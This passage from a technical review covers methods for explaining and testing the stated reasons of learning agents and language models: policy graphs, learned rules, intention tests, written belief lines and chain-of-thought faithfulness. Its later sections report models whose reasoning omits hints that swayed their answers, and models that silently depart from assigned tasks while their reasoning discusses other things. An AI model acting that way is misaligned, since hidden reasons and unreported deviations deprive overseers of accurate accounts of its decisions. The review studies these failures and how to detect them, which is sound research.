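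Contrastive questions, such as "Why the stairs instead of the lift?", are difficult for the same reason. The program can compare what followed each choice in the log, but if the robot almost never took the lift, it has little to compare. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think a proper answer needs a causal model as well as statistics.

### The ladder of intentions

Montese (2026) points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that the intention value mixes what the agent tends to choose with what its surroundings make easy. In a building where every corridor ends at the right door, a robot that moved at random would have an intention value of 1. Such cases were rare in Overcooked. In the cramped kitchen, an agent acting at random spent less than 0.1% of its time in states with an attributed intention.

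Montese is developing a remedy called potential intention, the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. In the lobby this is 0.9, because the robot could always take the stairs. Its actual value is only 0.72, so it must sometimes choose to do something else. But the comparison would not identify the random robot, because its actual and potential values are both 1.

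Policy graphs belong to a wider framework, the ladder of intentions, which a 2026 book chapter sets out. It sorts questions about any agent into levels, each of which contains the causes of the level below:

- Why did the agent take this action, and why did it believe that the action served its policy or plan?
- Why did it follow this policy, and why did it believe that the policy would fulfil its desires?
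- Why did it put one desire ahead of another?

The top level is the designer's own intentions. The ladder is a scheme for comparing agents, so it has no measured fit. A planner's rule about what an action changes and a Q-value for that action belong on the same level, because both describe the consequences of acting. We can therefore ask a BDI agent and a Q-learner the same question, but the Q-learner's answer will be worse, because a Q-value gives only how much the consequence is worth, not what it is.

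Montese and colleagues have applied policy graphs to data from real driving, with desires such as stopping at a stop sign. An explanation might be that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. If the car was also about to change lanes, a passenger could ask why safety came first. That question belongs to the third level, where work is still in progress.

### Rules learned from traces

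A description can also consist of rules. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, start from recorded states and actions and a set of hand-written predicates. Each step of the record becomes an example, which lists the predicates that were true, the action the agent took and the actions it did not take. A program called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. For robots that fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse, one of the rules was:

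carrying nothing ∧ requested shelf at most 1 cell to the north → move forward

The main measure of fit is the activation rate, which is how often the rules recommend a given action when the agent takes it. For two robots trained in a warehouse with 32 shelves, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the best rules missed more than two thirds of the robots' actions.

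The rate for loading a shelf grew considerably during training, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that loading has one clear purpose, whereas movements can replace each other, as three left turns replace a right turn. The vocabulary may also explain the difference, because the robots turn and move relative to the way they face, but the predicates do not include their heading. Unless "north" means straight ahead, a shelf to the north is a reason to move forward only for a robot that faces north. In another test, two agents kept a third away from a landmark, and all three could move directly up, down, left or right. The rates for movement were much higher in that test, which fits either explanation.

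The activation rate also ignores false alarms. For loading, it considers only the steps at which the robot loaded something, so the rule "always load" would score 100%. The examples discourage ILASP from learning such rules, but the activation rate can't be used to detect one if it does.

In a larger warehouse with 80 shelves, the rates fell for every action, though the rate for loading stayed fairly high. Veronese and colleagues also scrambled the values in the rules, for example by replacing "carrying a requested shelf" with "carrying another shelf". The fit worsened most when they scrambled the values for what the robot carried or where the requested shelves were. Because they altered the rules and not the robots' observations, the test shows which predicates the description needs, but only indirectly shows what the robots responded to.

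The rules kept changing after the average reward had levelled off, so the robots were still altering how they worked. A graph of rewards would not show this.

### An earlier attempt with a cognitive model

Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues had already fitted a description to a deep RL agent in *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, but they also used the activity inside its network. The agent played a small mission in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a green beacon gave a low reward and an orange one gave a high reward. It always clicked the orange beacon if there was one. This failed when the green beacon was in the way, because the agent's unit ran into it and the round ended.

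The description was a model in ACT-R, a computer implementation of a theory of human cognition. Each memory in the model contained a scene, the activity of 256 units in the network, and the action an expert would take, such as going around a blocked path. In each new scene, the model retrieved the memory with the most similar network activity and predicted the action stored in it. It then saved the new scene and that action as a new memory.

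| Scene | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Green beacon only | 99.95% |
| Orange beacon only | 89.39% |
| Both, with a clear path | 49.04% |
| Both, with green in the way | 36.04% |
| All scenes | 70.09% |

The model's failures were its most useful result. It kept confusing blocked and clear paths because the network's activity was much the same in both cases, and a separate cluster analysis found the same overlap. Somers and colleagues concluded that the agent had no concept of a blocked path, rather than having the concept but not knowing how to get around one.

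The model predicted the agent's choices less accurately than the simple rule "it clicks orange if it can", which would have been right every time. But that rule fits both diagnoses, and only one of them would show a developer that the agent needs to learn to recognise blocked paths.

### Choosing what to show an observer

An accurate description can still mislead its audience. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, therefore model the observer too. They assume that the observer reasons with a copy of the agent's model but does not know which plan or policy the agent is following. For every possible action or message, the program calculates how likely the observer would then be to infer the agent's actual plan or policy.

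The paper combines two earlier studies by the same researchers and adds a new method. In one study, a BDI agent announced steps of its plan, and people guessed its goal much sooner when it announced the most informative steps first than when it went through the plan forwards or backwards. The steps that directly achieved the goal were the most informative on average, so the delivery robot should mention handing over a parcel in room 12 before it mentions calling the lift.

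The other study changed the choices of an RL agent:

Q_legible(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · log P(the observer infers the right policy after seeing a in s)

Here α sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood. Suppose the robot has a Q-value of 6.0 for one corridor and 5.8 for another. Robots on their way to the charger often use the first, so someone who sees the robot there would assign a probability of only 0.5 to it making a delivery, compared with 0.9 in the second corridor. With α = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the scores become 5.65 and 5.75, so the robot takes the second corridor.

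Persiani and Hellström tested this on agents that walked through tunnels and preferred cells of one colour. As α rose from 0 to 5, a score for how clearly the agents' paths revealed their policy rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels they completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. This method changes the policy instead of only describing it. "I came this way so that you could tell I was delivering" would then be a faithful explanation, because the observer's likely inference is part of the score.

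Persiani and Hellström's new method keeps the policy fixed and highlights the cells that best convey it. In their examples, it highlighted obstacles and cells of the agent's own colour, but left out other colours because they would have suggested other policies. They illustrate the method with pictures but report no measurements or user tests. Because the method selects cells for what people will conclude from them, it might omit a cell that affected the agent's choice.

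### A predictive model inside the policy

Policy graphs use counts of logged events to estimate how the world responds to the agent. In some cases, the policy already contains that information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's policy.

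The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, fully visible to the agent. Every state must be reachable from every other, at least two actions must exist, and the transition probabilities must not change over time. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy for it. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

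The recovery works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which option it chooses. Suppose someone wants to know how often a lift jams. They tell the robot either to go left and ride the lift ten times with at most k jams, or to go right and ride it ten times with more than k. A competent robot picks the likelier option. If the lift jams on 30% of rides, the robot goes right when k is 2 and left when k is 3, and this switch shows that the rate is about 0.3.

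Richens and colleagues prove that the error for a transition with true probability P is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.23 if the agent can handle goals ten subgoals deep, and 0.07 if it can handle a hundred. If an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action, its policy provably contains no information about the probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's condition did not hold. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

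This result is compatible with Yau and colleagues' proof that a Q-value does not show what an agent expects to happen. Their proof concerns the Q-values for one task, while the recovery requires the agent's choices across many goals. The recovery theorem therefore does not apply to a delivery robot that has learned only to deliver.

A recovered model is also much less than a belief that the agent could report. Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that the policy encodes the model, but does not show that the agent plans with it or what the agent knows. The agent may be unable to consult the model when someone asks a question. The outsider gets a table of probabilities, which somebody still has to put into words.

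The recovered probabilities are also those of the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. A false belief often explains strange behaviour, as when a robot waits at a broken lift because it believes that the lift works. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, but it assumes that the agent has such a model and acts fairly consistently with it. The theorem also does not cover hidden facts, such as whether there is a wumpus in the next cell, which are the facts an agent most needs beliefs about.

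### Fitted or built in

A fitted description, such as a policy graph or a set of rules, requires only a log of the agent's behaviour, so a regulator or a customer could produce one without the developer's help. Fitting it leaves the agent's performance unchanged, whereas building structure into the agent can reduce performance, as the taxi's missed deliveries under the normative narrator showed.

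Fitting a description still requires some design by hand. People wrote the predicates for the policy graphs and the warehouse rules, and had to guess the desires. A poor guess leaves behaviour unexplained, as with the cook who could only pass things over the counter. Anyone who retrains the agent also has to fit the description again.

The two kinds of explanation can be wrong about different things. When the wumpus agent's shield removes a move, the stored beliefs are the cause, even in a layout new to the agent, because the program checks them every time. However, the beliefs may be wrong about the world. A fitted description may misrepresent what the policy does, especially in rare situations, where the description is based on few recorded steps or none.

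A designer can also combine the two, using built-in rules and plans to explain which options the delivery robot had and a policy graph to describe its learned preference among them. For example, parcels might have arrived on time after 95% of logged trips by the stairs and 60% of those by lift. These percentages are more informative than −4.5 against −7.5, and they accurately describe the robot's record. It would still take an experiment on the robot to find out whether punctuality made it prefer the stairs.

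## Checking that the stated reason drove the choice

Suppose the delivery robot takes the stairs and gives the reason "the lift is broken". A tester can put it back in the lobby with the same parcel and the same learned values, change that one belief to "the lift works", and see whether it still takes the stairs. This is easy when the belief is an entry in a belief base, but impossible when the reason comes from a description that somebody fitted to the robot's behaviour, because the robot then has no such belief to change.

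### Changing one thing

A full test has five steps:

1. Save everything that could affect the choice: the agent's beliefs, goals, learned values and latest observation, and the seed of its random numbers.
2. Find the belief or goal that the explanation cites, and write down what the agent should do if it were different.
3. Restore the saved state, change only that item, and let the agent choose again.
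4. Compare the choice with the prediction. If the agent chooses partly at random, repeat both runs many times and compare how often it takes each action.
5. Change something that the explanation does not mention. The choice should stay the same.

The prediction in step 2 needs to account for the robot's learned values, which are −4.5 for the stairs plan and −7.5 for the lift plan. After the tester changes the belief, both plans apply, and the robot still takes the stairs. A tester who expected it to take the lift would call the explanation false. But while the robot believed the lift was broken, only the stairs plan applied, and the robot never compared the values. "The lift is broken" correctly explains why the lift was not an option, and misleads only a listener who concludes that the robot would otherwise have used the lift.

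The tester can check the first claim by looking at the list of applicable plans, which should now include the lift plan. The tester can also check it by raising the lift plan's value to −3 in both runs. The robot then takes the lift if it believes the lift works and the stairs if it believes the lift is broken. So the belief can decide the choice, although it made no difference with the original values.

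Changing only one item can be difficult. If the robot senses the lift's signal again before it chooses, it will restore the old belief. If the tester adds "there is a smell here" to the wumpus agent's beliefs without deleting "there is no smell here", the agent will implicitly believe everything. The change may also give a neural network a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, and its response may reveal little about its normal behaviour. With a sealed robot, the tester can only change the world, for instance by repairing the lift. That may change other things the robot senses, such as the number of people in the lobby.

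### Testing for a goal

A tester can check whether a goal drove an agent's action by guaranteeing that the goal will be met anyway and seeing whether the agent still acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action, guaranteed to cause the same outcome, would be just as good for the agent. This definition covers the intention with which an agent acts, whereas Bratman was mainly concerned with settled plans for the future.

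In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payout is worth 50 to Bob, the garage is worth 20, and he does not care about the car:

| | Value to Bob of starting the fire | Value to Bob of not starting it |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 50 − 20 = 30 | 0 |
| If he gets the payout anyway | 30 | 50 |
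| If the car is destroyed anyway | 30 | 0 |

If the payout were guaranteed, Bob would rather keep his garage, so he intended to cause the payout. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it)

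and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this condition. EU is the expected utility, which Ward and colleagues calculate in a causal model of the world as the agent believes it to be. Y can contain several outcomes because an agent may need more than one reason. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these. The condition on smaller sets keeps out side effects, such as the charity's newsletter.

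The definition also holds an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's action made the difference. Suppose a recommender system earns a reward whenever someone watches, and a viewer falls asleep with the app running. The system gets its reward, but it did not intend this viewing, because the sleeping viewer would have counted as watching no matter what the system recommended.

A tester usually cannot read a trained agent's utilities or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of their definition of intention, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such guarantee and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility.

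Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One RL agent was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it. By this test, only the second agent intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues did not search for the smallest set of outcomes, a search they consider infeasible in practice.

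A trained policy can also fail the test because it cannot detect the guarantee. Suppose a colleague delivers the robot's parcel by hand. If the policy has no input for "already delivered", the robot will keep climbing the stairs, and the test will find no intention to deliver. A BDI agent that checks whether it has achieved its goal would stop. An explicit goal therefore gives the tester something to change and lets the agent respond to the change.

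Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4 in single conversations. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user to medical help. When GPT-4's task was to make the user say "banana", it stopped once the user did, but kept trying if the user said "apple".

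The test went wrong in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. The tester meant to guarantee an outcome but also changed something else. This is a constant risk with language models, since the only way to specify a change is often to add text.

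### Cups and written beliefs

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (November 2026) studies agents that write down a belief before every action. The agents are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. At each turn, the agent reasons, writes a belief line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4", and then either lifts a cup or gives its final answer. It sees all its past actions and observations, and its previous belief line.

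Untrained models often wrote that several cups remained possible and then guessed. An ordinary reward for the right answer does little to correct this, because a lucky guess earns as much as a careful search. The researchers' method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), instead rewards the agent for acting as the evidence warrants. The simulator knows the rules of the game, so after every observation it can compute the exact posterior, which is the probability of each possible answer given everything the agent has seen:

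posterior of an answer ∝ its prior probability × the probability of the observations if it is true

Suppose the agent has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which was empty. The red cylinder can't be under either of them, so cups 1 and 3 now have probability 0, and cups 2 and 4 have probability ½ each.

A teacher program then scores the agent's next action. It values an action by the logarithm of the chance of ending with the right answer, minus a small cost for each extra turn. With the settings in the paper, the calculation goes like this:

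- Answering now has a chance of ½, so its value is log ½ = −0.693.
- Lifting cup 2 or cup 4 settles the matter, so the agent can answer correctly one turn later. The value is −0.020, the cost of that turn.
- The difference is 0.673. The teacher divides it by a "temperature" of 0.1, which makes it strongly prefer the better option, and so answers with a probability of about e^(−6.73), or 0.12%.
- It would choose cup 2 or cup 4 equally often, so the probability of answering "cup 4" is 0.06%. The reward is the logarithm of this, −7.42.

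Lifting either cup gets a reward of almost exactly 0. The answer "cup 4" gets −7.42 even if the cylinder is under cup 4. The researchers also tried a variant that scores the belief line as well:

| Belief line | Action | RLVB reward | Reward in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| cups 2, 4 | lift cup 2 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| all | lift cup 2 | 0.00 | −2.64 |
| cups 2, 4 | answer "cup 4" | −7.42 | −7.49 |
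| cup 4 | answer "cup 4" | −7.42 | −17.34 |

The RLVB reward does not depend on the line. During training, the model samples several complete turns from the same point in a game, and the update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The update also changes how the model writes the line, since the line is part of the turn.

The researchers trained three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups. They also tested the models on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent explores a large picture through a small window, and in RoboQuest, it searches and tests things in simulated kitchens. The researchers counted evidence as sufficient when the most likely answer had a posterior probability of at least 0.95 or, in RoboQuest, when the agent had seen everything the task required.

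| | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy, in points | 8 to 22 | 12 to 15 | 14 to 33 |
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, before training | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
| The same, after training | 51% | 12% | 74% |
| Change in how often the belief line is exact, in points | −6 to +13 | −8 to −5 | 0 to +12 |

A belief line is exact if it lists every answer that the evidence still allows and no others. The last row shows that training did not consistently improve the lines, but it did make the agents' actions fit them better. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the line still listed several answers, untrained models that wrote belief lines committed to an answer 3 to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 0.1 to 2.2% for trained models.

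The trained agents became more accurate by answering later. With the same amount of evidence, they were no more accurate than the untrained agents, and on HiddenGames they were less accurate. Their steps were no more informative either. They also failed to answer in 19% of HiddenGames episodes, compared with 7% before training, mostly because they kept searching in Minesweeper. Two standard methods that train on the final answer alone did worse, leaving average accuracy 1 and 5 points below that of the untrained models.

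### Agreement without an edit

After training, someone who reads "Possible: cups 2, 4" can predict with good accuracy that the agent will keep looking, but writing the line may not be what causes it to do so. The agent can see its whole history and reasons before it writes. It may work out from the pictures that two cups remain, and then write the line and lift another cup because of that conclusion. In that case, changing the line would not change the action.

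*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* reports no experiment in which the researchers edited the line. The closest evidence comes from turns when the line and the observations called for different actions. In the three tabletop tasks, which include the cups, the observations sometimes settled the answer while the line still listed several. The trained agents then kept searching 76 to 99% of the time, as the line implied. They may have been following the line, but misreading an observation could also have produced both the line and the action. In one game, the agent lifted cup 4, saw the orange cylinder it was looking for and mistook it for a yellow one. It wrote "Possible: 5" and answered cup 5. After that misreading, it would have given the same wrong answer even if it had never consulted the line.

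In the opposite mismatch, when the line listed a single answer too early, the trained agents gave a final answer on 73 to 81% of turns in the tabletop tasks but on only 7 to 33% in Minesweeper and a maze game. The same kind of line led to different behaviour, so something else must also have affected the choice.

On HiddenGames, agents trained with the variant that rewards the line answered on 91 to 95% of the turns when their line listed one answer but the evidence still allowed several, compared with 32 to 57% for ordinary RLVB. They followed their lines more closely, even when the lines were wrong, and were no more accurate. Agreement between belief and action is therefore a poor target on its own.

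Writing a line seems to have some effect. Asking the untrained models for one raised their accuracy in eight of the nine settings, by 3.8 points on average. But this compares having a line with having none, and the request may just have made the models reason more carefully.

A direct test would stop the model just after the line, replace "cups 2, 4" with "cup 4", and let it continue. The reasoning above the line usually contains the same conclusion, so the tester should repeat the test with that reasoning removed. The line affects the choice if the agent picks cup 4 in either run, and only reports it if the agent picks another cup in both.

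### A policy that cannot see its history

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) withholds the history from the policy. Its agent plays text adventure games and consists of two language models. The first maintains a list of claims about the game, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". The second is the policy, which chooses the action and receives only the goal, the newest observation and the current list. The researchers train both models together by RL. They forbid the first model to write plans or intentions, so that it cannot pass instructions to the second.

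The list is the agent's only memory, so if the agent saw a key in the kitchen ten steps ago and the list does not mention it, the policy cannot use that fact. The wumpus agent is limited in the same way because its Q-table has one row for each belief base, but the cups agent can always look back at its earlier observations.

The design does not show which claim on the list affected the choice. The policy may ignore most of them, and may decide from the newest observation alone. The design also does not guarantee that the policy interprets the words as a person would. Two models trained together and rewarded for the same success could give "probable" a meaning that only they share, although the first model's extra rewards for correct and consistent claims make this less likely.

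Singh and colleagues changed the written beliefs as a whole. The success rate fell by 22 to 23 points when they left the first model untrained by RL, by 33 to 34 when they replaced the labelled claims with a plain summary, and by 5 to 14 when they allowed only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown". The agent's performance therefore depends on what the list of beliefs contains. To check an explanation such as "I went to the kitchen because the key is probably there", the tester needs to change "probable" to "doubtful" in that claim alone and watch the next move.

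The full agent succeeded in 73% of games with the smaller of two base models and 79% with the larger. Agents trained by RL to choose actions directly from the history succeeded in 58% and 74%, respectively. With the larger model, the full agent did worse than the direct RL agent in cooking games, at 69% compared with 75.5%.

A belief can drive the choice and still be wrong. Singh and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The agent's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. They describe 0.28 as better than the 0.25 baseline, but it is slightly worse. Part of the error may come from the scoring method, which treats "unknown" as a probability of 0, so a true claim with that label counts as completely wrong.

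### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but this text may not give their actual reasons. The usual test is to ask a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure." If the answer changes to B, the hint probably changed it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that when reasoning models trained by RL relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

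The wording of such figures matters because they may cover only some of the answers. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method for more faithful reasoning, starts with questions that the model answers correctly and adds hints towards wrong answers. Its score is the share of answers switched to the hinted one in which the model admits the hint's influence. If 50 of 200 answers switch and the model admits the influence in 10 of them, the score is 20%, because the 150 answers that did not switch are not counted.

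In July 2026, models still often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) collected examples of this and had to reject only three cases because the model had openly deferred to the hint.

Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) checks whether each step is necessary for the answer. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained by RL to reason, 74 to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on a set of medical questions. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the figure was below 18%.

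This is consistent with the result on hints, because a model's answer may depend on every step it writes even when the text leaves out the hint that pushed it towards B. A user who wants to know the reason for a choice therefore needs both tests, the first to check whether the text contributed to the answer and the second to check whether the text includes everything that did.

How much the reasoning text contributes also depends on the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into the reasoning to check whether the model carries them forward, and finds that the result depends on the task's difficulty. In its review of earlier work, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

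*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (November 2026), which has the newest measurements, reports that the less certain a model was of its answer, the less faithful the final step to that answer tended to be. The rank correlation between confidence and faithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across all combinations of model and dataset. Faithfulness had no consistent link with correctness, so a right answer is no sign that the stated reasons are the real ones. The stated reasons are least dependable in close calls, when people may most want to hear them.

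Models also omit things from their reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models silently departed from their assigned task. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's typically assessed whether the content was safe, which looks responsible to a reader who has not seen the original instruction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments to find such cases in ordinary use. In some of them, the reasoning contains nothing false but omits an important part of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the action from it.

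*Position* (2026) describes a test that needs no planted hint. The tester writes a new prompt that changes the factor the model described as decisive in its reasoning. The reasoning is faithful if the model's behaviour on both prompts matches the rule it stated. This is the same test used on the delivery robot, except that it changes the prompt instead of a belief. *Position* also suggests training models to pass the test. The experience with the belief lines is a reason for caution, since a model could learn to follow its stated rule more closely without making better choices.

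### What the design guarantees and what needs a test

In a hybrid agent, the design itself settles some of these questions. Anyone who can read the program knows that a shield removes an action whenever its condition fails, and needs no experiment to confirm it. The learned parts are different:

| Design | What the design guarantees | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A shield or norm filter removes actions | The stored facts and rules made the action unavailable | Switch the filter off: would the agent have taken that action? |
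| Learned values choose among written plans | The agent had the goal, and the plan's condition held | Change the belief or goal: does the agent pick another plan? |
| A learned policy receives the state of a rule's automaton | The policy has access to that state | Change the state but not the agent's position: does the action change? |
| The agent adds up separate values for each type of reward | The parts add up to the value it used | Change the factor it cites, for example by emptying the lobby: does the choice change? |
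| The policy sees written beliefs but no history | Past events affect the choice only through those beliefs | Change one claim: does the next action change? |
| The model sees its history and writes a belief before acting | The belief came before the action | Replace the belief, with and without the reasoning above it: does the action change? |

If the program has no bugs, the guarantees hold in every situation, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a test covers only the situations in which someone ran it. If a learned policy passes in all of 100 situations drawn at random from normal use, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). A robot that makes a thousand choices a day could then give up to about thirty false explanations a day.
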